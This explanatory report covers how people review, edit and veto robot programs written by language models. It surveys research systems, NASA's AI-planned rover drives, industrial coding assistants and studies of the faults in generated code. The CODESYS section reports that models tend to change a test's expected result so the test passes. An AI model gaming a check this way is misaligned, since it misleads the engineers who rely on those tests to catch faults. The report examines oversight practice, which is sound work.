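# Human review, editing and veto of robot code written by language models

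## What is reviewed when a language model writes a robot's program?

Human review of robot code means that a person checks a program written by a language model before a robot runs it. The need is recent because engineers wrote the programs for most of the history of robotics. They specified which sensor to read, which motor to move and when to stop, and they rewrote the program when the task changed. Large language models, which learn to continue text by training on very large collections of writing and source code, can now write such a program in seconds from a sentence of ordinary English. The person who types the sentence may not know how to program, and the program may run only once. Someone is still responsible for what the robot does. This report calls that person the operator, or the reviewer while they are checking a program.

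In robotics, a policy is a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Policy code is a policy that a language model writes as a program, usually in Python. The program calls functions from a robot API, a fixed set of named functions such as `move_to(x, y, z)`, and rarely drives the motors directly. Each function runs a good deal of code written by engineers.

### One instruction, several programs

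*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described the method that gave its name to a family of such systems. The researchers, working at Google, tried it on an arm that drew on a whiteboard, an arm that moved blocks and toy fruit around a table, and a wheeled robot in an office kitchen. They used OpenAI's Codex as the language model, without further training.

All the information about the robot goes into a prompt with two parts, hints and examples. The hints are mostly import lines, which list the functions the program may call. Each example is an instruction, written as a Python comment, followed by the code that carries it out. The user's new instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model continues the text with code.

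One of the paper's instructions tells the robot to keep moving blocks to the right as long as any block with an area above 0.2 is to the left of the red bowl. The model responds with a short program that calls `parse_obj` to get the names of the blocks that fit the description. While that list isn't empty, the program adds 0.1 to the first coordinate of each block's position and calls `put_first_on_second`, which picks the block up and sets it down at the new position. Then it calls `parse_obj` again to update the list.

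A reviewer can easily follow that loop but cannot tell from it which blocks will move. Calling `parse_obj` prompts the language model with the English description, and the model writes a second program in reply. That program compares each block's position with the bowl's and calls `get_objs_bigger_than_area_th` to check size, but that function does not exist yet. The system parses the code to find undefined functions, has the model write them, and repeats the process on the new functions until none are undefined.

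| Part of the program | Who writes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level loop | Model | Repeat until no block fits; move each one by 0.1 |
| Reply to `parse_obj` | Model | Which blocks lie left of the bowl |
| `get_objs_bigger_than_area_th` | Model | Which of those exceed the threshold |
| `get_obj_bbox_area` | Model | How to compute an area |
| `get_pos`, `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`, `put_first_on_second` | Engineers, in advance | Where things are; how the arm picks and places |

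The fourth row shows why the lower layers matter. The generated function calculates an object's area as that of the upright rectangle enclosing it. A square block turned by 45 degrees fills only half of that rectangle, so the function counts it as twice its real size. A reviewer who read only the top-level loop would not see this.

With layering, the strongest model passed 95 per cent of a set of 37 robot-programming problems, compared with 81 per cent without it. Liang and colleagues add that layered code is easier to read. That seems right for the top level, where a good function name spares the reader some detail, but a reader who stops there is trusting that the name accurately describes what the function does.

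Timing also makes review difficult. The source code of Hugging Face's *Code as Policies Tabletop Manipulation Interactive Demo*, a simulated version of the block-moving robot, shows the order of events. The system prints the top-level program, fills in the missing functions and starts execution. Each call to a parser such as `parse_obj` then sends a new request to the model while the program is running. In the block example this would happen again after every round of moves, so part of the code does not exist when the arm first moves. With the paper's settings, under which the model always gives its most likely output, the second reply would probably match the first, but nothing in the procedure compares them. The problem is greater with agents that revise their own code between runs.

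### What stood between the code and the robot

Liang and colleagues describe a system that runs a static check on the generated code before the robot acts on it. This is an automatic test that examines the program's text without running it. It looks for import statements, special variables whose names begin with two underscores, and calls to `exec` and `eval`, the Python functions that run text as code. If it finds none of these, the system runs the program by passing it to `exec` with two dictionaries, one holding everything the code may call and an empty one for whatever the code creates.

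This check protects the computer. An import could load a module that deletes files, and a nested `exec` could hide code from the check. None of the rules concerns speed, position or people nearby. The demo uses an even cruder version, which searches the text for "import" and for a double underscore, and replaces `exec` and `eval` with functions that do nothing. It would reject a line that made the robot say "important", because the word contains "import". It would not catch a line that sent the gripper a metre too far.

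The procedure has no step for a person to approve the program. The demo prints its code and runs it without a pause. A debug setting generates the top-level program without running it, but the parser calls then don't run either, so their code never appears. People do their work earlier, when they write the prompt. In their appendix, Liang and colleagues warn that a bug in an example makes the output unreliable, and advise a prompt engineer who sees wrong code to check the examples for mistakes first.

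The paper lists readability among the method's benefits, since policies written as code are "interpretable" and people can modify and reuse them. Its closing discussion includes the caveat that "we cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori". Both can be true, because a reader can see that a line adds 0.1 to a coordinate without knowing whether 0.1 is right for this table and these objects. In simulation, the programs succeeded in 62 to 98 per cent of trials, depending on the kind of task.

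In *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, a post on Google's research site, Liang and Zeng (2022) warned that generated programs may cause unintended behaviour in physical hardware "unless manually checked per runtime". They proposed an automatic remedy, a set of built-in limits on the control functions, but admitted that new combinations of familiar functions would need more work. In an article of the same title for Last Week in AI, Liang wrote that he thought it unlikely that anyone would consider such systems safe enough for real products until someone could reliably test and bound what the models produce.

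### A user "on the loop"

Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Robotics*, made a person's judgement part of the procedure. Their pipeline, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. The designers define a library of high-level robot functions with descriptive names.
2. They write a prompt that states the task, lists the permitted functions and adds any constraints.
3. The user evaluates the code that ChatGPT returns, by reading it or by running it in a simulator, and replies with comments on its quality and safety.
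4. After as many rounds as that takes, the final code goes onto the robot.

Microsoft's *ChatGPT for Robotics*, the web page that accompanies the paper, describes deployment as the last step, which can follow when the user is "happy with the solution".

Vemprala and colleagues use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently from most writing on automation, where a human in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it, and a human on the loop watches and can interrupt. They base the distinction on who writes the code. In conventional robotics, a specialised engineer is in the loop because every improvement requires that engineer to write more code. With ChatGPT, the user is on the loop, gives instructions and objections in ordinary language, and may have no technical training. This user still judges the program before deployment, which most writers would call being in the loop.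 Elsewhere in the paper, they also want a human on the loop to monitor the robot and step in when it behaves unexpectedly, so they use "on the loop" for work both before and during the run.

One of their dialogues shows the third step in practice. The user wanted a simulated drone to reach a goal in small steps, moving only when its forward sensor showed at least 10 metres of clear space, and turning back towards the goal after each step. ChatGPT's first program left out the turn back. The user pointed this out, then noticed that the revised program ignored the drone's current heading when it computed the next step. ChatGPT made a local change each time. Neither comment addressed another fault in the first program. When the way is blocked, an inner loop sets the heading to `yaw+30` and measures again, but it never updates `yaw`. If the drone were still blocked after that turn, the loop would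 set the same heading forever.

The paper offers dialogues of this kind as demonstrations and does not count the faults that users caught or missed. In its design, the safety of the code depends on the user's evaluation, even though the user may be non-technical. Someone who cannot read Python can judge the code only by the simulator and the model's own explanation. Vemprala and colleagues still insist that language models should not have full control of a robot, especially in safety-critical work, and that human supervision should come before execution.

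### Code that sends messages

Some generated programs work at a lower level than `move_to`. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used framework in which a robot's software consists of separate programs (nodes) that exchange messages over named channels (topics). For example, the topic `cmd_vel`, described in *Understanding topics* in the official ROS documentation, carries a velocity with a linear and an angular part. In an older ROS tutorial, a command keeps a simulated turtle moving by sending it a linear velocity of 2.0 and an angular velocity of 1.8 once a second. A topic can have several senders and several receivers, as another edition of the ROS tutorial notes, so a reviewer cannot tell from one node's code which other nodes are commanding the same robot.

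### What a person can do, and what a person can see

Review, editing and veto are separate powers, and a design can grant one without the others. Review means inspecting a program, its plan or its simulated motion before the robot moves. A veto is a refusal to let the program run, which is possible only if the system waits for an answer. A person watching the Code as Policies demo can read the program but can't veto it, because the system doesn't wait. Editing means changing the program, either by hand or by telling the model what to change. The drone's user only told the model what to change. With either method, approval of the original program does not carry over to the edited one.

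The first thing a person can review is the instruction itself. In another drone task from Vemprala and colleagues, the user wrote "Fly to the turbine" in a scene that contained two turbines. ChatGPT responded with a question about which one the user meant, as the prompt had allowed. This settled the ambiguity before there was any code to read.

A plan comes next, which lists the steps in ordinary words or named actions. For the request to move a Coke can a bit to the right, Liang and colleagues compare a plan in the style of earlier systems (pick up the can, move a bit right, place it) with their own program, which adds 0.1 to the gripper's y coordinate. A person who approves the plan has approved the order of the steps but not the exact distance, which is specified only in the code.

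Readers can see the numbers in the code, but they also need to know what the numbers refer to. In the Coke can program, right is the positive y direction, while in the block program it is the positive direction of the first coordinate. The words "toward the right" become a shift of 0.1 in the block program and 0.3 in another of the paper's listings. The generated program also doesn't show how the functions it calls work. According to Hugging Face, the demo's pick-and-place function does no collision checking, so an arm working at a crowded table may knock into things. Readers can't tell this from the generated program, which would be the same if the function did check.

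Simulated motion, the last of the four objects of review, can reveal such a collision to someone who can't read Python. But it reveals only what the simulator contains. The demo takes exact object positions from the simulation and uses no vision model, whereas Liang and colleagues attributed many failures in their experiments with real robots to inaccurate object detection. A reviewer could watch a flawless simulated run and have no warning of such failures.

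## How do working systems put a person between the code and the robot?

Several systems built since 2025 make the robot wait for a person's approval, unlike the Code as Policies demo. They differ mainly in what they show the operator and how much the robot may do after one approval.

### A drone swarm that waits for confirmation

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "propose-and-confirm" design for drones that search a disaster area. The operator states a goal by voice or by marking an image. A language model turns the goal into a plan for the whole swarm, including the Python script that will control the drones.

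The test mission used three simulated drones. One mapped obstacles from high up, one searched for body heat at 10 to 30 metres, and one relayed messages to the base. The script had to coordinate all three and obey strict rules, such as keeping the search drone above 50 metres wherever the area was still unmapped.

The operator sees the plan in three forms: a short summary in ordinary language, the model's reasoning (on request), and the code itself. If the operator confirms, the code goes directly to the simulator or to the drones' control interface. If the operator refuses and explains why, the system treats the objection as a high-priority constraint and the model plans again. No drone flies until the operator explicitly confirms the plan, and one confirmation covers the whole mission.

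The model writes both the summary and the code, so the two may not match. An operator who reads only the summary approves code they haven't seen. Ji and colleagues do not report which of the three forms their operators read.

Ji and colleagues send the confirmed code directly to the drones, so the model can't add a new mistake between the confirmation and the flight. They claim this ends up "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution", but it does nothing about a mistake that was already in the code when the operator approved it. They did not measure the detection rate, which is the share of faulty programs that a reviewer rejects or corrects, so we don't know how often such mistakes get through. They also did not measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound programs that a reviewer rejects.

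They measured whether missions succeeded. Ten operators, three of them novices, each tried four arrangements in ten scenarios, which made 100 trials per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Successful missions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 1,295 s |
| Basic model, without the added knowledge and examples | 11% | 393 s |
| Full planning system, no review | 62% | 387 s |
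| Full planning system with review | 94% | 463 s |

Review added 76 seconds to the average mission and raised the success rate by 32 percentage points. Thirty-eight missions failed without review and 6 failed with it, so the operators may have caught 32 of 38 faults, a detection rate of 84 per cent.

The causes of the failures don't support that reading. In 19 of the 38 unreviewed failures, a drone flew into a wind zone. The simulator creates these zones at random places more than 60 seconds into a scenario, so an operator could not have found them in the original plan. The other 19 failures came from a badly placed relay drone (12) and from route errors among obstacles (7). If the operators had prevented all of these but none of the wind failures, 81 per cent of missions would have succeeded. Assuming that the reviewed missions would otherwise have failed in the same ways, at least 13 points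 of the improvement came from avoiding wind. The paper's example is an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the swarm to avoid the northwest quadrant. Some of the benefit credited to review may therefore come from supervising missions already under way.

Ji and colleagues also report that the system replanned successfully in 97 per cent of the cases that operators flagged. That figure measures how well the model responded to objections and leaves out the faulty plans that nobody flagged. All six failed missions happened after an operator had confirmed a plan.

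It is also unclear whether the operators' workload was higher or lower with review. They rated it on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, where a lower score means a lower workload. The results table gives 28.3 with review and 42.8 without it, but the text reverses the two numbers.

### A robot arm that shows its plan first

Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, put the check earlier. Their robot is a UR3e, a small industrial arm from Universal Robots, controlled through ROS 2. The operator speaks an instruction and ends it with the word "execute", which sends the instruction to a planner. The planner produces a plan, which the operator confirms or revises before anything moves.

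The researchers built two planners. In the simpler one, the language model writes the list of sub-tasks itself. The other uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for planning problems, and works like this:

1. Engineers write a fixed file that describes the actions the arm can perform.
2. The language model translates the operator's instruction into a second file, which states the problem to solve, including the goal.
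3. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If it finds none, the process stops there.
4. The operator reads the sequence and confirms it or asks for a change.
5. Another software agent turns each approved step into calls to ROS 2 functions, and a motion-planning library computes the arm's path.

The third step guarantees that the plan reaches the goal in the file, but the file may contain the wrong goal. If the operator asks for the green block and the model writes down the red one, Fast Downward will return a valid plan for moving the red block, and only the operator can notice the mistake. A short list of named actions makes such mistakes easy to spot.

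When the operator rejects a plan, the system produces a new one. In one demonstration, the operator responded to a plan with "Swap the action order", and the system corrected the sequence before the arm moved.

The operator approves the sequence of actions but not everything that follows from it. The agent in the fifth step is built with the same language-model toolkit as the planner, although it can only choose from a fixed set of functions. The arm's path does not exist yet when the operator approves the plan. Errors in perception don't appear in the plan either. The step "pick up the red cube" would read the same if the estimate of the cube's position were several centimetres off. In a test with 25 simulated objects, the vision system named 85 per cent correctly, and its position estimates had a typical error of 5.4 centimetres.

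Sangchai and colleagues tested the planners on 13 tasks, with 65 trials in total. The simpler planner succeeded every time and the PDDL version 91 per cent of the time, a difference they attribute to the model occasionally failing to write correct PDDL. They also conclude that the human check "effectively mitigates action hallucinations", meaning model errors that would become wrong physical actions. However, they didn't give operators faulty plans and count how many they caught, so their evidence for this shows only that people can revise a plan.

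The arm also has a spoken "STOP" command, which took an average of 1.41 seconds to work. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel about 35 centimetres in that time. The operator's check of the plan is more useful for faults that could do damage within that distance.

### Two drives on Mars

The most detailed field report of checking concerns NASA's Perseverance rover. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover drove two routes on Mars that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had planned. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the model wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a language made for Mars rovers. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so the engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) could not have stopped the rover in time and had to do all their checking before they sent the commands.

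For the Perseverance rover's first AI-planned drive on Mars, the rover team had a route and the result of a simulation to examine. The route was a chain of waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the team ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables.

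The engineers edited the route instead of accepting or refusing it whole. Anthropic describes the changes as minor and gives one example. At a narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the overhead images the model had used, so the rover's drivers divided the route more finely there. They could not have found this problem by reading the commands alone. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

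People approved one drive at a time but not each steering move within it, because Perseverance steers itself around obstacles between waypoints.

The model's developer describes the edits. NASA JPL mentions the simulation but not the edits, and says the route was made without input from human route planners. Neither organisation reports how long the review took or lists all the changes. The example shows how a careful expert check works, but two successful drives are too few to show how often such a check would miss a fault.

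### What industrial suppliers tell the engineer to check

In factories, an engineer usually approves a program in development software and then loads it onto a controller. Many of the new coding assistants write code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run machines such as conveyors and often the equipment around a robot.

CODESYS, which makes widely used software for programming these controllers, gives the most specific advice. Its add-on, released in April 2026, lets a language model read and change a control project directly. The model can write code, compile it, run a static check and correct the errors it finds. In CODESYS's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, the company says that the software does not yet allow the model to carry out several steps without a person's confirmation at each one. It also lists faults that kept appearing in its internal trials:

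- The model copies the same control logic into several programs, and the copies drift apart as people change them.
- It sets the starting value of a variable in several places, so a later change may miss one.
- It calls a library function with the wrong parameters. The code still compiles if the data types match, but the machine does something else.
- It buries settings in the code, where the people who set up the machine can't find them.

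Only the third fault directly changes what a machine does on its first run. The others make later changes risky, which matters in a factory where a program may run for years. The list does not cover speed, reach or people near the machine.

CODESYS warns that changes made by AI are often too complex for a person to validate reliably by review alone, and it calls high test coverage a prerequisite. It also warns that models tend to change a test's expected result to make the test pass, so the engineer has to review changes to the tests too. The model's changes to the project take effect immediately, so the engineer may reject a change only after it has taken effect, and the current version has only limited ways to undo it. CODESYS therefore recommends keeping earlier versions of the project. It plans to let engineers review the finished result instead of confirming each step. Siemens already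 describes its Eigen Engineering Agent in similar terms, as a tool that checks and revises its own work before returning it.

Other suppliers give more general instructions. In the manual for its PLC Agent, WAGO (2026) warns that generated code may contain errors and advises customers to test all of it before use. The company accepts no liability for damage from untested output and prohibits use where a failure could immediately endanger life. Beckhoff promises in *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* (2026) that engineers will review and approve every result before the software applies it. It reports productivity gains of 20 to 30 per cent in internal tests and pilot projects, but gives no figures on errors caught or missed.

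Among robot makers, KUKA puts the most emphasis on simulation. Its *Artificial intelligence in industrial automation and manufacturing* warns that testing AI-generated code directly on a physical robot controller "still poses risks". KUKA's assistant runs on an ordinary computer, and *iiQWorks.Copilot* presents this as a chance to validate and adjust the output before deployment. The company doesn't say what to look for. ABB's *ROBOT PROGRAMMING MADE FASTER, EASIER, AND MORE ACCESSIBLE* says the user needs a basic understanding of robotics because the assistant can't program a robot alone.

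The assistants can also help set up the simulation that the engineer relies on. One from Siemens generates the collision pairs, which are the pairs of objects that the simulator checks for contact. If the assistant leaves out a pair and the engineer doesn't notice, the simulation could show no collision even when those two objects pass through each other.

Some suppliers also advertise robots that act on a request without human approval, though their promotional descriptions are brief and may leave out a confirmation step. FANUC's *Generative AI × Robots* and *Physical AI* describe robots that turn a spoken request into a Python program and carry it out. Beckhoff's *Physical AI with TwinCAT CoAgent for Operations* (2025) presents an industrial robot programmed by voice in much the same way. Research systems can omit approval deliberately. In *Auto-HSI* (2026), a robot swarm receives new code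 while it is operating, and a program checks that the code is valid and compiles. If the check fails, the code goes back to the language model for correction without involving the operator.

Evidence from deployments is scarce. None of these suppliers reports how often engineers reject generated code or how many faults they miss. KUKA did not begin field-testing its assistant with selected users until March 2026, according to MTDCNC's *KUKA Launches AI-Assisted Simulation Field Test* (2026). Zhou's master's thesis, *Automating Flexible Manufacturing* (2026), notes that checking robot code against physical constraints still depends on slow manual simulation by experts.

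People still have a lot to prepare when that simulation is automated. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026), simulator feedback helps to accept or reject programs for ABB robots, but people first set up the virtual work cell, the tools and the signal connections. A mistake in that setup could affect every program the simulator accepts.

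The people who do the checking may also change. Albergotti (2026), in *Applied Intuition wants to turn robotics into child's play*, reports on a service meant to let customers with almost no technical background validate that a robot or vehicle behaves safely. It will go mainly to large companies at first. The JPL engineers could correct a route because they knew the terrain and the rover, and a novice would probably lack that knowledge.

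### Approval per step, per program or per mission

These designs require very different numbers of decisions from the operator. For example, a robot might do 40 tasks in an eight-hour day, with 6 steps in each task and a new program for every task. The operator could approve each step, each program, or each mission of ten tasks. For the last column of the table, suppose that one step in 20 contains a fault, that faults occur independently, and that the operator notices all of them.

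| Approval for each | Decisions per day | Steps covered by one "yes" | Time between requests | Refused at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 240 | 1 | 2 minutes | 12 |
| Program | 40 | 6 | 12 minutes | About 11 |
| Mission of ten tasks | 4 | 60 | 2 hours | Nearly all 4 |

The operator has the same amount to read in every row, which comes to 40 minutes a day if checking a step properly takes ten seconds. Fewer requests mean less time lost to interruptions, but they reduce reading time only if the operator reads less carefully. When requests are frequent, people may also get used to approving them.

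The last column helps explain why the drone system and the Mars team allowed corrections. An operator who could only accept or refuse a 60-step mission would refuse almost every time, and each refusal would send back 57 good steps along with about three bad ones.

An operator who approves one step at a time can see the results of the earlier steps before deciding. But some faults appear only in the order of the steps. In the drone mission, a descent to 20 metres is allowed only over mapped ground, so the operator can't judge a request to descend without knowing where the mapping drone has been. An operator who approves the whole mission at once can see the order, but has to decide before knowing about later events, such as a change in the wind.

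Program approval falls between the two. The ROS 2 arm uses it, with one plan for each spoken instruction. So does *RoboCritics* (2026), where the user approves proposed fixes and can simulate the revised program before it goes to the robot.

The number of decisions changes again when a factory reuses a program. If one approved program performs all 40 tasks every day, the engineer's single decision covers 10,000 runs over 250 working days. The step-by-step confirmations in CODESYS don't alter this, because they apply to project changes, not machine movements. The engineer has to judge the program for conditions that may not arise until months later, such as a worn gripper or a new part on the conveyor.

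## What goes wrong in generated robot code, and which faults can a reader see?

A reviewer who reads a program can object only to the faults visible in its code. Several research groups have run generated robot code many times and recorded how it fails. Their results suggest that reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults by reading as models improve, because stronger models make fewer of the visible mistakes.

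### Four ways to fail

In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed breakdown of faults. They had eight language models write code for eight simulated tasks, from grasping an object to opening a wine bottle, and varied how much information the instructions gave. Most runs used VoxPoser, a 2023 system in which generated code maps out where the gripper should go, and the rest used Code as Policies. They tested 216 combinations of task, instruction and model 50 times each, for a total of 10,800 runs. They sorted the failures into four types, which they call Nonsense, Disorder, Infeasible and Badpose.

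Nonsense means that the output contains something the system can't run, such as a sentence of explanation or a forbidden statement. One of their examples of failed code begins like this:

```python
import numpy as np
```

Import statements are ordinary Python, but the prompt prohibited them because they interfered with automatic execution. The example code in the prompt contained some, so a model that copied the examples too closely would fail. In these cases the robot stopped and did nothing more.

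Disorder means that the steps come in the wrong order. For the instruction to put rubbish in a bin, one output in the paper first has the robot pick up the rubbish and return to its starting position. The next two lines are:

```
composer(open gripper)
composer(move to the top of the bin)
```

In VoxPoser, the model writes separate code for each `composer` line. Here the robot lets go of the rubbish before reaching the bin. Swapping the two lines would fix the program.

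Infeasible means that the code asks for something the robot physically can't do. In these experiments the cameras could see further than the arm could reach, and nothing checked the positions before the model used them. An invented example, for an arm with a reach of 85 centimetres, would be:

```python
move_to(1.10, 0.00, 0.20)
```

The simulated arm went to the edge of its workspace and stuck there, with the step still unfinished.

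Badpose means that the gripper arrives in the right place at the wrong angle. Another invented example:

```python
move_to(0.40, 0.10, 0.25)   # the bottle cap
close_gripper()
```

The position may be exact, but neither line sets the gripper's angle. In the wine-bottle task, the robot consistently reached the planned point near the cap, but its gripper was usually at the wrong angle, and it sometimes pushed the bottle away or damaged it. Ying and colleagues blame the motion-planning algorithm, which treats both the gripper and the bottle as single points.

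The next table gives the eight models' average success rate in VoxPoser. The shortest instructions named only an object and an action ("throw the rubbish"). Longer ones added a purpose ("drop the rubbish into the bin"), and the longest also added a condition, such as the limits of the robot's workspace. The first three tasks had no separate version with a purpose.

| Task | Distinct actions | Object and action | With purpose | With condition |
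|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1 | 69% | – | 84% |
| Move | 1 | 73% | – | 83% |
| Rotate | 1 | 68% | – | 81% |
| Slide a block to a target | 1 | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| Change a clock | 2 | 57% | 65% | 72% |
| Take out a light bulb | 2 | 58% | 62% | 70% |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 2 | 50% | 59% | 69% |
| Open a wine bottle | 3 | 14% | 18% | 27% |

Success fell as the number of distinct actions rose, and it improved with more detailed instructions. However, the wine bottle task is the only one with three actions, so its low success rate may be due more to the bottle than to the number of actions. Part of the gain in the last column comes from how runs were scored, because Ying and colleagues counted a run as a success if the model answered that the object was out of reach. They tested Code as Policies only on the three simplest tasks, and its averages were similar, at 65 to 85 per cent.

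More detail had its clearest effect on the order of the steps. In the rubbish task, the shortest instruction led to 90 programs with steps out of order in 400 runs, and adding the purpose cut this to 24. A reviewer can therefore ask for the purpose, if the instruction leaves it out, before any code is generated.

The averages hide a large difference between models. Adding up the failures that Ying and colleagues list for VoxPoser gives these totals for a weak model and a strong one, each with 1,050 runs:

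| Type of failure | GPT-3.5-turbo | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 487 (71%) | 32 (13%) |
| Disorder | 75 (11%) | 26 (10%) |
| Infeasible | 33 (5%) | 69 (27%) |
| Badpose | 90 (13%) | 124 (49%) |
| All failures | 685 | 251 |

About four in five of GPT-3.5-turbo's failures were Nonsense or Disorder, which a reader could find in the code. For DeepSeek-V3, the share was less than one in four. Some of this drop arises because each failed run got only one label, so a program that never started was not also counted as reaching for something too far away, even if it would have done so. Still, DeepSeek-V3 had more Infeasible and Badpose failures, 193 compared with GPT-3.5-turbo's 123.

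Human readers add little against Nonsense, since the program stops by itself. Reading the program helps most with Disorder, which accounts for about a tenth of the failures for both models. This share depends on the tasks, because a program with only one action has no order to get wrong. In the rubbish task, 11 of DeepSeek-V3's 30 failures were Disorder.

### What newer models achieve

The models in that study are old by now. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven simulated tasks such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. Programs that seven of the researchers wrote by hand for these tasks succeeded in 88.5 per cent of trials on average. No model matched this when it had to write the whole program in one attempt using only basic functions. The researchers had an advantage,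 though, because they could run and debug their programs first.

Models did better when they could see the result and write more code. Fu and colleagues' system, CaP-Agent0, combines drafts from several models and receives a written description of what changed in the scene after each attempt. It equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. On a broader set of 30 tasks, in which the researchers swapped objects' positions or changed the instruction, its average success rates were only 12 to 26 per cent.

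*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 14 household tasks, also in simulation. These tasks depend on spatial language, such as an instruction to reach the second tool from the left. Each model wrote one program per task and improved it over ten practice runs, using feedback from the simulator. The researchers then froze the program and ran it in 22 to 48 new situations per task, 469 in all.

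| Model that wrote the program | Completed the task | Completed it or made progress towards the right target | Acted on a wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.4% | 66.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.3% | 61.2% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 39.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.1% | 37.1% | 7.2% |

The two small, open-weight Qwen models rarely acted on a wrong target because 83 to 87 per cent of their runs ended without a decision. The three large models completed far more tasks, but in roughly a quarter of all runs their programs performed the right action on the wrong object or put an object in the wrong place.

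This experiment also shows a limit of reading code, because each program was frozen and ran unchanged every time. Claude Fable 5.1's program for reaching a particular hardback in a bookcase completed the task in 48 per cent of 48 runs, and nobody could have told from the code which runs would succeed. A careful reader might still have found a weakness, such as a rule that works only when all the books are in view, and predicted that the program would sometimes fail.

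Programs written by experts have the same problem. In Fu and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, the human-written program for stacking one cube on another succeeded in 21 of 25 trials and failed in the other four, although its text was the same each time.

### Details lost between the prompt and the program

In an early study, *Forgetful Large Language Models* (2023), Chen and Huang examined how models handle numbers and constraints supplied by the user. They asked ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA-2 to program a robot arm to pick up a measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put the cylinder back. The prompt gave the sizes of the objects and described the available functions. Each model tried ten times, and none of the 30 programs completed the task.

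In 29 of the 30 programs, the model made up facts, typically by inventing dimensions for the cylinder and the beaker when the prompt contained the real ones. Twenty-eight had physical errors, such as an unnecessary step. One program poured the liquid correctly, then lowered the cylinder to the beaker and opened the gripper.

Only five programs contained faults that would trigger an error message, such as a missing import or an undefined function. The other 25 would have produced no error message. An invented cylinder height looks like any other number, so a reader can catch it only by comparing it with the prompt.

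Chen and Huang describe the models as "forgetful". Telling them to treat everything in the prompt as fact did not solve the problem. The researchers had more success when they added a function that looked up the dimensions, so that the model no longer had to copy them, and ended the prompt with a reminder of the main constraints. With these changes, 18 of the 30 programs completed the task, according to the study's results table. The other 12 all included at least one error of the kind that Python reports.

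Calling an undefined function can be dangerous on a robot. Python reports a missing bracket before it runs anything, but it reports an undefined function only when it reaches the line that calls it. By then the arm may be holding a full cylinder over the bench. A static check can look for undefined names before the robot moves, and software is better suited to this than a human reader.

These models are long out of date, and the experiment covered a single task. The advice to let the program look up a measurement, instead of having the model copy it, is still useful because reviewers then have fewer numbers to compare.

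### Where the evidence of a fault lies

The studies sort faults by what went wrong, but a reviewer also needs to know where to look. The evidence may be in the program text, the functions it calls, the scene around the robot, or only in the robot's motion.

| Where the evidence lies | Example | What the reviewer needs besides the program |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | The gripper opens before the arm reaches the bin | The instruction and the prompt |
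| Robot API | A saved position becomes wrong when the robot drives | Documentation or source code of the functions |
| Scene | The detector picks out the wrong object | Camera images, detector output, measured positions |
| Motion | The elbow hits a shelf on the way | A simulation or a slow trial run |

#### In the program text

A missing step can be harder to notice than a wrong one. Fu and colleagues print a program that a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, wrote for stacking a red cube on a green one. It looks up where both cubes are and continues as follows (simplified here, with the comment reworded):

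```python
placement_position = green_cube_position + [0, 0, 0.05]
goto_pose(placement_position)
open_gripper()   # let go of the red cube
```

The robot never picked up the red cube, so there is nothing to release. A reader who skims the comments could easily miss this, because each line makes sense on its own and the comment describes a sensible ending. One clue is that the program looks up the red cube's position and then never uses it.

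The program in the same listing places the red cube 0.05 metres above the green cube's position. That height is right only for cubes of a certain size, so a reader can't tell from the listing alone whether it is correct. After further training, the model wrote a program that picked up the red cube and calculated the height from the sizes of both cubes. On the real robot, the model's successes at this task rose from 3 to 19 out of 25 trials.

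#### In the robot API

Some lines are correct or incorrect depending on how the engineers wrote a function. Chen and colleagues document an API for a mobile robot in which all positions are relative to the robot's base. When the base moves, every saved position becomes out of date. Consider this invented program, which uses their functions to reach for a cup one metre ahead:

```python
cup = api.pixel_to_point(u, v, "head")    # (1.0, 0.0, 0.8)
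api.move_base(0.5, 0, 0)
api.move_ee_to(cup, arm="auto")
```

Suppose a program stores a cup's position as 1.0 metre ahead of the robot, then drives the robot half a metre forward. The cup is now only half a metre away, but the variable still contains 1.0, so the arm reaches half a metre past the cup. A reader who knows that positions are measured from the robot can see this fault at once, but one who assumes they are fixed to the room would approve the program.

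Two other properties of this API are just as easy to miss. The function `move_ee_to` moves the hand in a straight line but does not control its angle, so a program that calls it can have the Badpose problem. Every motion call also returns whether it succeeded and, if not, a reason such as "blocked" or "stalled". The three-line program above does not check this result. If a chair stopped the base after ten centimetres, the program would still reach for the cup.

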